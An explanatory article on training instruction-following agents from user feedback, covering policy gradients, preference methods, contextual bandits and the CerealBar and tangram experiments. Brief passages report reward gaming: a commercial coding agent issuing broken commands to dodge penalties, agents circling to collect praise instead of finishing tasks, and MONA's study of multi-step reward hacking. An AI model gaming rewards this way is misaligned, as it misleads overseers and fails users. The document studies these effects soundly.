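# Learning from Natural-Language Feedback in Instruction-Following Agents

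## Agents, instructions, feedback and reward

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that carries out requests made in ordinary language. Chat assistants, coding assistants and some robots are examples. People react to what an agent does by thanking it, complaining, correcting it, rephrasing the request, or moving on without saying anything. Learning from natural-language feedback means using those reactions to train the agent to do better later. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

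Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to York on Tuesday. The agent books a seat for Monday, and the user writes, "No, Tuesday." The request is the instruction, and booking the Monday train is the action. The agent chose the action using its policy, a rule that gives each possible action or word a probability. Perhaps the policy gave Monday 60%, Tuesday 30% and Wednesday 10%, and the agent sampled Monday at random from these. The reward is a number that measures how good the action was, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward on average.

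*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. Its two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and it earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it learns a policy of heating the room when it is cold. The thermostat's designer can define the reward in one line, but nobody can do that for "booked the train the user wanted". That reward has to come from the user, and users mostly give feedback in words.

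Someone therefore has to choose how to turn a reaction into a number, and that choice affects how the agent behaves. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer doesn't, and 0 if the editor shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Different reward values could raise or lower this threshold, so the editor would show fewer or more suggestions.

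### Sorting the reactions

Feedback is explicit when the user gives it on purpose as a judgement, and implicit when someone has to infer it from what the user does next. Researchers use these terms differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback by form. A button or slider is explicit because a system can read its value directly, while any sentence is implicit because a model must interpret it first. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) also counts "great!" as implicit, along with rephrased requests. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls "that worked" explicit and a repeated query implicit. Intention is the more useful test because it shows where a system could mistake ordinary behaviour for a judgement. A user who types "No" means to pass judgement,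 even if a model has to interpret the word, whereas a user who asks again may simply have had a second thought.

The other distinction, based on content, is between evaluative feedback, which rates how good the action was, and directive feedback, which specifies how it should have been different. For Wang and colleagues, "thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, while "you should have checked the file first" is also directive. An older survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), makes the same distinction but uses the terms evaluative and corrective, and adds that a correction implies the action was wrong. Feedback also varies in how specific it is. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) write test feedback at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what is wrong with it, and how to fix it. In the train example,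 these would be "No", "Wrong day" and "No, Tuesday".

| Reaction to the Monday booking | Explicit or implicit | Evaluative or directive |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Explicit | Evaluative |
| "No" | Explicit | Evaluative |
| "No, Tuesday" | Explicit | Both |
| "I need a train to York that leaves on Tuesday" | Implicit | Evaluative by inference; directive as far as the new wording adds or stresses something |
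| Silence | Implicit, if it is feedback at all | Weakly evaluative at most |

Silence is hard to interpret. A user who says nothing about a Monday ticket may be content, may not have noticed, or may have given up and booked by phone. Metz and colleagues note that a system can read silence as agreement when the user had the chance to object. Chen and colleagues treat moving on to the next goal as a sign of success. In the basic scheme of Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, an action that draws no reaction yields no training example. This is the most cautious of the three approaches.

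This matters largely because reactions are common in long conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in 109 real chatbot conversations, annotated turn by turn, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback.

### From a reaction to a changed policy

Once the reaction is a number, the most direct way to use it is a policy gradient update. The simplest version, REINFORCE, goes back to a 1992 paper by Williams. With θ for the model's adjustable numbers (its weights), x for the situation including the instruction, a for the action, r for the reward and α for the size of the step, the update is:

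change in θ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability the policy assigns to action a given x, and the ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. As Lambert explains, a positive score moves the weights in that direction and a negative score does the opposite.

Suppose the agent keeps one adjustable score per day, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and updates the scores with a large step size, α = 1. The Monday booking receives a reward of −1. Monday's probability falls from 60% to about 44%, while Tuesday's rises from 30% to 44% and Wednesday's from 10% to 12%. Tuesday gains the most only because it was already the likelier alternative. The calculation doesn't use the word "Tuesday", so a thumbs-down would have had exactly the same effect.

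Negative rewards also need careful handling because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so repeated negative updates can become too large. Chen and colleagues assign a reward of −0.1 to a negative reaction and +1 to a positive one, and shrink the negative update further as the action becomes less likely.

A simpler method avoids the problem by ignoring failures altogether. Fine-tuning on good examples keeps the actions that drew positive feedback, discards the rest, and trains the model to reproduce what is left by minimising:

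loss = −log π(a | x), summed over the good examples only

This amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for good actions and 0 for all others. The Monday booking therefore contributes nothing to the update. If the agent then books Tuesday and the user writes "thanks", the model trains on the second booking, but its situation x now includes the words "No, Tuesday". The model therefore practises obeying a correction, which is slightly different from getting the day right the first time.

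Preference methods start from comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs two answers to the same request and a person's choice between them. Write h(y) for log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much likelier answer y has become under the current policy π than under the starting policy π₀. With y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the other, the loss is:

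loss = −log σ(β·h(y₊) − β·h(y₋))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

The trouble for learning from users is that they rarely see two answers. The person going to York saw one booking and rejected it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, asks only for single answers marked good or bad:

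loss for a good answer = λ · (1 − σ(β(h(y) − z)))

loss for a bad answer = λ · (1 − σ(β(z − h(y))))

The reference point z is the average of h over the answers the current policy would give, so an answer counts as a gain only if its likelihood has risen by more than this average. The weight λ can differ between good and bad answers, which helps when complaints far outnumber thanks. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who modelled how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

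Training without paired answers seems to sacrifice little performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept just one answer per request from a public data set, they lost 72% of the training data, but KTO still beat DPO trained on the full pairs. KTO also puts almost no weight on examples that strongly contradict the current policy, which helps when an example is mislabelled by accident but hurts when it is hard and correctly labelled. KTO isn't always the best choice, though. When Chen and colleagues compared REINFORCE, KTO and fine-tuning on good examples, fine-tuning performed best, despite being the crudest method.

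### Users and paid annotators

All of these methods can rely on judgements from people who never use the agent. Most people first heard of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this form, as the technique behind ChatGPT. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT's forerunner, InstructGPT. The developers first trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples. They then used human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. In the last stage, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers.

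An annotator's job is to judge answers to other people's requests, usually before release, whereas a user judges answers to their own requests while trying to get something done. An annotator shown the Monday booking would notice the wrong day but would not know whether the user could make a 6 a.m. departure. However, annotators answer every question they are given, while users comment only on what they happen to see, and only when they feel like it. The reward model trained on annotators' choices can also score any number of new answers.

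It is less clear who counts as a user in experiments, because researchers often have to hire their users. Suhr and Artzi's agent took instructions in a card-collecting game from crowdworkers who knew that their button presses would train it. These crowdworkers still count as users because they wrote the instructions and needed the agent's help to score.

### Weights, context and memory

An agent can also act on "No, Tuesday" without any training. The correction stays in the conversation, so the model reads it and makes the next booking for Tuesday. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this helps by asking models to revise faulty answers with and without the feedback. On answers with planted errors, a large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without, and a small one fixed 77.9% with and 42.7% without. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the large model's rate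 from 70% to 89% and the small one's from 26% to 53%. The real-conversation figures are less reliable because an automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and its agreement with human checkers was good on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poor on the real complaints (0.24).

A correction of this kind is lost when the conversation ends, unless a memory system saves it as a written note and includes the note in later conversations. This leaves the weights unchanged but gives the model more text to read each time. A weight update requires no note and affects everyone who uses the updated model.

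Wang and colleagues compared weight updates with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, by counting how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply reliably suited the user. When three users shared one model, weight updates took 10.3 sessions on average, and the memory systems took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, weight updates had almost no advantage, taking 15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both memory systems. The users were language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, with preferences as simple as a minimum length, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how the methods would handle people's more complex preferences.

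Which of the three is right depends on what the correction is about. If the user asked for Tuesday and the agent booked Monday, the agent misread an instruction, and changing the weights could prevent the same error for other users. If the user gave no day, "No, Tuesday" is new information about that user's plans. Training on it would bias the agent towards Tuesdays for everyone, and saving it as a standing note might spoil the same user's next trip. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. Their filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints it examined as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

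### Rounds of deployment and retraining

Training on users' reactions usually proceeds in rounds. Developers deploy the agent, collect its interactions, turn the reactions into rewards or labels, and retrain the agent for the next round. Suhr and Artzi begin with a policy trained on human demonstrations and, after every round, retrain from scratch on all the data so far. They treat each action as a contextual bandit problem, which means that they credit it with only its immediate reward. Chen and colleagues follow the same cycle but use a feedback decoder instead of buttons. The decoder is a model that reads the user's reply and labels the preceding action positive, neutral or negative.

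*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial coding agent that gets new weights as often as every five hours, after they are checked against a set of tests. The updates are frequent because the REINFORCE formula assumes that the policy being trained also produced the actions, and after each update the older data comes from a slightly different policy. A live comparison showed small gains: the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training can also reinforce behaviour that only avoids bad scores. For a while the agent issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them.

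Developers tolerate this because the signal costs little. Suhr and Artzi's longest experiment used paid players and cost \$15,944 for 46,573 instructions, or about 34 cents each. People who use a product for their own purposes react to it for free, though someone still has to build the system that processes their reactions.

Feedback also addresses the mistakes the agent is making now. Demonstrations show what a competent person would do, including in situations that the agent already handles or never encounters. A complaint about a Monday ticket identifies a fault in the current version, and once a round of training has fixed it, later complaints are about whatever is still wrong. When Suhr and Artzi compared the two kinds of data over three rounds, the agent that learned from feedback performed as well as one trained only on demonstrations, while using less than half as many demonstrations.

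## Treating each action as a contextual bandit problem

In the simplest bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to win as much as possible over many pulls. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees a clue before each pull. For an instruction-following agent, the clue is the situation, including the user's request, and each available action corresponds to a slot machine.

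Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, define the problem formally. They had in mind a website that must pick one advertisement for each page visit. With k possible actions, every turn has three steps:

1. A fixed probability distribution produces a context x and k rewards, one for each action, all between 0 and 1.
2. The learner sees x but none of the rewards.
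3. The learner picks one action and sees the reward of that action only.

Suppose the context is a request for a Tuesday train, and the rewards are 1 for booking Tuesday and 0 for Monday or Wednesday. An agent that books Monday sees a 0. It doesn't see the 1 that Tuesday would have earned. (In a harder version of the problem, the learner never sees the reward at all, only a reaction that depends on it.)

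Theorists measure how well a learner does by its regret over T turns:

regret = T · (average reward of the best policy) − (expected total reward of the learner)

The best policy here means the best one the learner can choose. The agent that books Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% earns 0.3 on average, while the best policy earns 1. The agent's regret is therefore 0.7 per request, or 70 over a hundred such requests if it never learns. Nobody can measure regret directly in a deployed agent, because it depends on rewards that stayed hidden. Researchers mainly use it in proofs, including proofs about how much damage dishonest users can do.

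The hidden rewards also force the learner to explore, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Langford and Zhang's algorithm alternates between taking one random action and following its best guess for a while, and it follows its best guess for longer as its guesses improve. In the worst case they analyse, regret over T turns grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average regret per turn halves only when the number of turns rises eightfold. If one policy is clearly better than the runner-up, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. While exploring, the agent sometimes gets a user's request wrong in order to learn.

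Supervised learning does not have this problem, because every training example includes the right answer. The label "Tuesday" determines the reward for all three bookings.

Full reinforcement learning is harder than a bandit problem because the agent's action affects which situation it meets next, and the agent tries to maximise reward summed over the future. In Langford and Zhang's definition of a contextual bandit, the next context does not depend on the last action. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents contextual bandits as a transition from plain bandits to full reinforcement learning.

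Suhr and Artzi treat each step their agent takes as a separate contextual bandit problem. This is a deliberate simplification. The bandit definition fits a task like booking a single ticket well, but their agent walks around, and each step changes what it sees next.

### What a discount factor of zero gives up

Reinforcement learning usually controls how far ahead an agent looks with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its return:

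return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

A discount factor of 0.9 makes a reward one step away worth 90% of an immediate one. If the discount factor is zero, later rewards count for nothing, and the agent maximizes only the immediate reward for its current action.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "turn right and get the card by the pond", but it turns left and walks forward three steps. The user isn't sure where it is heading until the third step, then presses a negative feedback button. The rewards for the four actions are 0, 0, 0 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the return for the left turn is 0.9³ × (−1), or about −0.73, so training makes the turn less likely. With γ = 0, the turn's return is 0, so training doesn't penalize it. The whole penalty falls on the last forward step, which would have been fine if the agent had been facing the right way.

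If the user had pressed the button at the turn itself, a discount factor of zero would have worked. How much it harms learning therefore depends on how promptly and how often people react. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes this as forcing the trainer to micromanage, because the agent learns which steps earn praise but not what the steps are for.

They tested this by having online workers train a simulated robot to cross a small grid to a goal, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. In one version, the robot returned to the start whenever it reached the goal and continued collecting reward. They then put an obstacle on the shortest route. Of the robots that had learned the task with γ = 0.99, 9 out of 19 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did with γ = 0.9, and none did with lower values, because the short-sighted robots had learned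 only the route that was now blocked.

An agent that looks further ahead can run into what Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem. People who train agents tend to praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments they examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose agents performed very badly. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and collect an average reward of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, its expected return from circling forever is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. If reaching the goal ends the session, and so ends the praise, the agent gets a higher return by never reaching it.

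Knox and Stone observed this when they modelled the feedback that 19 people had given while teaching a simulated car to climb a hill, then trained new agents to maximise the modelled feedback. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Agents with low discount factors did much better. Letting the grid robot continue after it reached the goal removed most of the problem, but a user's request normally ends.

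*MONA* (2025) makes a related argument in AI safety about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes a series of steps that together earn high reward without doing what its designers wanted. It proposes training on immediate reward alone, but including in that reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement. The agent has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer can't follow, because the first steps would earn no approval. One-step hacks are still possible. A user who presses the negative button as soon as the agent turns the wrong way acts as this kind of overseer, but only if they can see where the turn leads.

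### TAMER and COACH

Robotics researchers had trained agents with approval and disapproval for years before anyone combined the method with language instructions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict how much approval each action would get from its trainer, then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER uses a discount factor of zero, on the grounds that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences before reacting to it, so the agent doesn't have to.

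The trainer's reaction arrives late, however. Knox and Stone assume nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and spread the credit for each press over several recent actions. In one of their tasks, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they treat all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

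TAMER agents learned quickly but didn't become especially good. When nine people trained agents to play Tetris, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that a trainer's approval of an action depends on how the learner behaved earlier, whereas TAMER treats approval as a fixed property of the action. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking over certain squares. In the first two attempts, some workers saw the dog cut straight across the forbidden squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout path, and others saw it take the best path. In the third attempt, every dog took the roundabout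 path. Workers judged the dog by whether it had improved. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of this path an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout path, and −10.8 if it had taken the best path.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

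A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

Q(x, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation x and then following the current policy, and V(x) is the expected return from following the current policy from the start. The advantage, Q(x, a) − V(x), is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour, and it approaches zero as that action becomes the usual behaviour. The COACH algorithm is the REINFORCE update with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward.

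This is the best theoretical case for a discount factor of zero. Q already includes future rewards, so if people give feedback in proportion to the advantage, an agent that learns only from the latest feedback still improves its long-run return until it reaches a local optimum. The dog experiment partly supports that condition, since it shows that the sign of the feedback changes with the agent's past behaviour, but not that its size is proportional to the advantage. A user who can't yet tell how a turn will affect the rest of the conversation also can't judge that turn's advantage.

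The researchers also compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving it a rapid burst of reward presses. Later the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off. TAMER had treated the single press as a low measurement compared with the earlier burst, so its estimate for staying still dropped below its estimate for moving. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

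### From button presses to rewards in CerealBar

TAMER and COACH agents learned one task at a time. Suhr and Artzi wanted an agent that could follow instructions it had never seen, and they trained it in a game called CerealBar. Two players move around a shared 3D world and collect sets of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number. A human leader plans and types instructions for the agent, which plays the follower. The agent sees only part of the world, from its own position, and has five actions: forward, backward, left, right and stop.

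The leader can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent moves, as often as they like. A reboot button ends an execution that has gone badly wrong and counts as a final negative press. The instructions are in ordinary language, but the feedback consists of button presses, so the agent doesn't have to interpret comments, only work out which action each press was about.

Each positive press counts as f = +1 and each negative press as f = −1. If wᵢ is the time when action i starts on the leader's screen, and vⱼ is the time of press j, the reward for action i is:

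rᵢ = sign of the sum of all fⱼ for which wᵢ < vⱼ − d ≤ wᵢ₊₁

Here d is the human reaction time, which Suhr and Artzi set at 0.2 seconds. The formula moves every press back by d, sums the presses that then fall between the start of one action and the start of the next, and keeps only the sign of the sum. If there are no presses or they cancel out, the action gets no reward and yields no training example.

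The table shows an invented execution in which the agent acts once a second. The last column shows the effect of propagation, a second step in which the agent's developers fill some of the gaps.

| Action | Start (s) | Presses (s), then the same after subtracting 0.2 | Sum | Reward | After propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.0 | None | – | None | +1 |
| Forward | 1.0 | + at 2.1 → 1.9 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
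| Forward | 2.0 | None | – | None | −1 |
| Right | 3.0 | − at 3.5 → 3.3; − at 3.8 → 3.6; + at 4.1 → 3.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Forward | 4.0 | + at 4.6 → 4.4; − at 5.1 → 4.9 | 0 | None | None |
| Stop | 5.0 | − at 5.6 → 5.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without the correction for reaction time, the press at 2.1 seconds would count towards the second forward step, which started only a tenth of a second earlier. The right value of d depends on the task and the people giving feedback. A later version of COACH, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used a delay of just over a second.

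The formula alone gave a reward to only 63.1% of the agent's actions. Suhr and Artzi reasoned that a press often refers to several recent actions, since a leader may wait a few steps to see where the agent is going. Under their propagation rule, an action without a reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, if that action is within eight actions. The one exception is a negative reward for stopping, which doesn't spread backwards, presumably because stopping in the wrong place doesn't necessarily mean the earlier steps were wrong. This is why the last forward step in the table still has no reward.

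In the earlier example of the left turn, propagation gives −1 to the turn and to all three forward steps. This correctly penalizes the turn, but it also penalizes two more steps that were fine. If the leader had pressed the positive button at the first forward step, the turn would have received +1. Propagation restores some of the influence of later rewards on earlier actions that a discount factor of zero removes. It is cruder than discounting because it copies the later reward in full and only as far back as the nearest gap.

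Suhr and Artzi also removed some examples that were likely to mislead. If the agent picked up a card and got a negative reward for it, they discarded the actions that followed. If it got a positive reward for completing a set that didn't match, they discarded that action and didn't propagate its reward. With these rules, 82.2% of actions had a reward. They checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of rewards were wrong, no more than before propagation.

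### Learning from actions an older policy chose

Suhr and Artzi reuse the data from every round, so many of the recorded actions come from much weaker versions of the agent. This violates REINFORCE's assumption that actions are sampled from the policy being trained. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the difference.

Write q(a | x) for the probability that the deployed policy gave to an action, and π(a | x) for the probability under the policy now in training. The average reward that the new policy would earn in situation x is:

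Σ π(a | x) · r(a) = Σ q(a | x) · [π(a | x) / q(a | x)] · r(a)

The sums run over all possible actions. The right-hand side averages over the old policy's choices, so multiplying each recorded reward by π/q gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward. Langford and Zhang prove the basic case. If the old policy booked Tuesday 30% of the time and the new one always does, each recorded success with Tuesday counts as 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33. These successes make up 30% of the record, so the estimate correctly averages 1. The method can't evaluate actions that the old policy never took.

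Improving this estimate means following its gradient. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient for one recorded example is the REINFORCE update multiplied by π/q. Suhr and Artzi then cap the weight at 1:

update direction = c · r · ∇ log π(a | x), where c = min(1, π(a | x) / q(a | x))

The human demonstrations they start with simply get a reward of 1 and a weight of 1.

The weight matters most for negative examples, because their loss (log π for a reward of −1) can fall without limit. The old policy chose the Monday booking with a probability of 60%, and we assume each day has one adjustable score, as in the earlier softmax example. The table shows how strongly a single example pushes Monday's score down as training makes the booking less likely.

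| Current probability of Monday | Loss without weight | Push without weight | Weight c | Push with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6% | −2.81 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.094 |
| 0.6% | −5.12 | 0.994 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.06% | −7.42 | 0.9994 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

Without the weight π/q, the update against a mistaken action gets stronger as the action becomes less likely, and it never stops. In a neural network, where all actions share the same parameters, this can swamp what the network is learning from other examples. With the weight, the update fades as the action's probability π approaches zero, because it follows the gradient of r · π/q, which for a negative example is highest when π is zero.

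The cap deals with the opposite case. If the old policy gave a good action a probability of 1% and the new one gives it 50%, the uncapped weight is 50, so that one example counts as much as fifty examples with a weight of 1. Capping the weight limits this influence but can bias the estimate.

Inverse propensity weighting doesn't correct for changes in the people giving the feedback. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right that people judge an agent against its usual behaviour, someone who gave a positive press in the first round may have meant only that the action was better than they expected from the agent. By the eleventh round, the same action might earn a negative press, yet the old reward stays in the training data.

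### Eleven rounds with human players

Suhr and Artzi first trained the agent on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. They then ran 11 rounds with paid players, who gave 46,573 instructions over 3,368 games. Since nobody had recorded the correct path for each instruction, other workers watched samples of the agent's behaviour and judged whether it had done what the leader asked. Executions the leader rebooted counted as failures.

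Accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last, though most of the gain came in the first six rounds. Players also went from giving negative feedback on 10.1% of actions to 4.7%, and from agreeing that the agent had completed everything they asked after 27.7% of games to 59.8%.

Some of this improvement could have come from the players, who had weeks of practice at giving instructions the agent could follow. Instructions that asked for several cards at once, which are harder to carry out, fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of the total, and players mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often. To separate the players' adaptation from the agent's learning, Suhr and Artzi brought back the original agent at the end and randomly assigned players to either it or the final agent, without telling them which. The original agent now scored 70.4%, and the final one 83.6%.

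The original agent did 3.7 points better when it was tested again later, because its users had adapted. That is about a fifth of the 16.9-point rise from its first score of 66.7% to the final agent's 83.6%. The other 13.2 points are the gap between the original and final agents when both worked with the same pool of players at the same time, which is strong evidence that the training worked. This gap may slightly overstate the final agent's advantage, since the players had most recently practiced with versions much like it.

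A second experiment compared five ways of training over five rounds. Each version played 200 games per round, and every player was assigned to all five versions in turn. Propagating rewards made little difference. The agent with propagation led in the third round, 80.3% to 78.1%, but the agent with the simple formula, which gives a sparser signal, soon caught up.

Negative feedback mattered more. An agent trained without it kept pace at first but had fallen behind by the fourth round, scoring 76.8% against 81.0%. This is in tension with the result from Chen and colleagues, whose best method discarded failures. One possible reason is that pressing a negative button is unambiguous, while Chen and colleagues had to infer dissatisfaction from text, and a wrongly inferred complaint teaches the agent to avoid good behavior.

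The fourth version started with only about a quarter of the demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2%, much faster than any other version's, so learning from feedback doesn't require a good initial agent. But users do have to tolerate a poor one at first. In the first round, players rated only 2% of their games with this agent positively, and unpaid players might not have come back for a second. The fifth version is the demonstration-only agent from the comparison described earlier. It stopped after three rounds because demonstrations were limited.

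Suhr and Artzi chose the bandit approach largely because it needs fewer examples than methods that maximise long-run reward, and every example required a person's time. They didn't test it against those methods. Their results show that a discount factor of zero worked well enough in a game where leaders watched every step and reacted to most. Users who read only the finished result of a long task have far fewer chances to catch a mistake along the way.

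### Reward from watching people follow instructions

An earlier study, *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), used the same game with the roles reversed. The system led and wrote the instructions, and a person followed them. The system had a plan for where the person should go, so it could compare that plan with the path the person took. After each instruction, the person also answered two yes-or-no questions about whether they had been able to follow it correctly and whether it was grammatical.

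If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the system's plan. If both were yes and the person had followed the plan, it became a positive example. Sometimes both answers were yes but the person had not followed the plan. Suppose the plan was to collect a red card, but the system wrote "get the blue card", and the person did. The instruction doesn't match the plan, but it accurately describes what the person did, so the researchers kept it as a positive example paired with the person's actual path, and nobody had to write a correction.

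Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of instructions that led people to complete the intended task rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. User adaptation explained none of this gain, since the original system scored 44.8% in the first round and 45.1% when the researchers brought it back in the last. Training the original system for longer on its original data raised its score only to 49.6%. A version that ignored people's answers to the yes-or-no questions and relied on whether they completed the task did about as well on task completion, although its users less often said that the instructions were correct.

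Each action here is a whole sentence, which makes the weighting problem more severe. If training raises the probability of each word in a ten-word instruction from 50% to 90%, the probability of the whole sentence rises by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Kojima and colleagues therefore give every positive example a weight of 1 and apply inverse propensity weights only to the negative ones. They kept the weights on negative examples because training on those examples without the weights produced a system that was "largely unusable".

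Treating a sentence as one action also means that every word in it shares one reward. If a person reads "turn left and get the yellow star" and finds yellow triangles, they give a negative answer, and training then lowers the probability of "turn left" along with that of "star". Over the 14 rounds, the system also used fewer and fewer different words and left out landmarks that people needed. In samples of 100 failed instructions, the number that were too vague rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last, even as failures became much rarer. Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers may have made up for missing details by looking around until they found the card, so the vague instruction received the same reward as a clear one.

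A leader who could type feedback would have avoided the first problem by writing "left was right, but they're triangles" and the second by writing "which tree?" Suhr and Artzi named feedback in natural language, and eventually two-way dialogue, as a promising next step because it carries much more information than a button press, though this also makes it harder to learn from. They suggested first using button presses to improve an agent's understanding of language, then moving gradually to feedback in words. Chen and colleagues later moved to feedback in words with their feedback decoder.

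## Reading a reward from what the user says next

When people give feedback in words instead of pressing a button, the system has to turn those words into a reward. A feedback decoder first labels each action positive, neutral or negative, based on the user's reply and the situation in which the agent acted. A fixed rule then converts the label into a number. Users don't have to do anything special, so developers can run a decoder on past conversations.

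Chen and colleagues argue that a model that misunderstood a request can still understand the complaint that follows, because people express approval and frustration in only a few ways, whatever they are talking about. They say "great" or "not again", repeat themselves, or move on to the next thing. Someone who knows no chemistry could overhear a chemistry lesson and still tell whether the teacher liked a student's answer. If language models can do the same, an agent can grade its own past actions even on a task it usually fails, without help from a stronger model.

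In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a small-talk chatbot. A classifier read each message from the chatbot's partner and estimated whether the partner was satisfied. If the partner seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. The researchers reasoned that noticing a mistake is easier than avoiding one. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier caught 84% of the messages that showed dissatisfaction, and 84% of the messages it flagged did show it. A hand-written list of complaint phrases raised few false alarms but caught only 27%. But training the chatbot on those of its own replies that seemed to satisfy people made it worse at picking out what a person would have said.

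### ReSpect and the tangram game

Chen and colleagues tested their method, ReSpect, in a two-player game called MultiRef. Both players see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes, but in different orders. Three to five of them are targets, and only the speaker knows which. The speaker, always a person in the main experiment, describes the targets in writing. The listener, played by the agent, selects and deselects shapes. Each player has up to ten turns, and the pair wins if exactly the targets are selected before the turns run out.

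The shapes are hard to describe because the same one might look like a bat, a lowercase w or a spaceship. Speakers therefore tend to describe one or two targets at a time and react to each attempt. In one game, the speaker asked for a rabbit facing right, and the agent picked something else. The speaker replied, "no that is a bird, try again", and the agent picked another bird.

The agent was IDEFICS2-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that handles text and images. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 90 successful turns from games between people, after which it won 31% of its games. The decoder was the same model without this training, and it stayed fixed while the agent improved. It received only the text of the conversation, so it couldn't check the agent's choice against the shapes.

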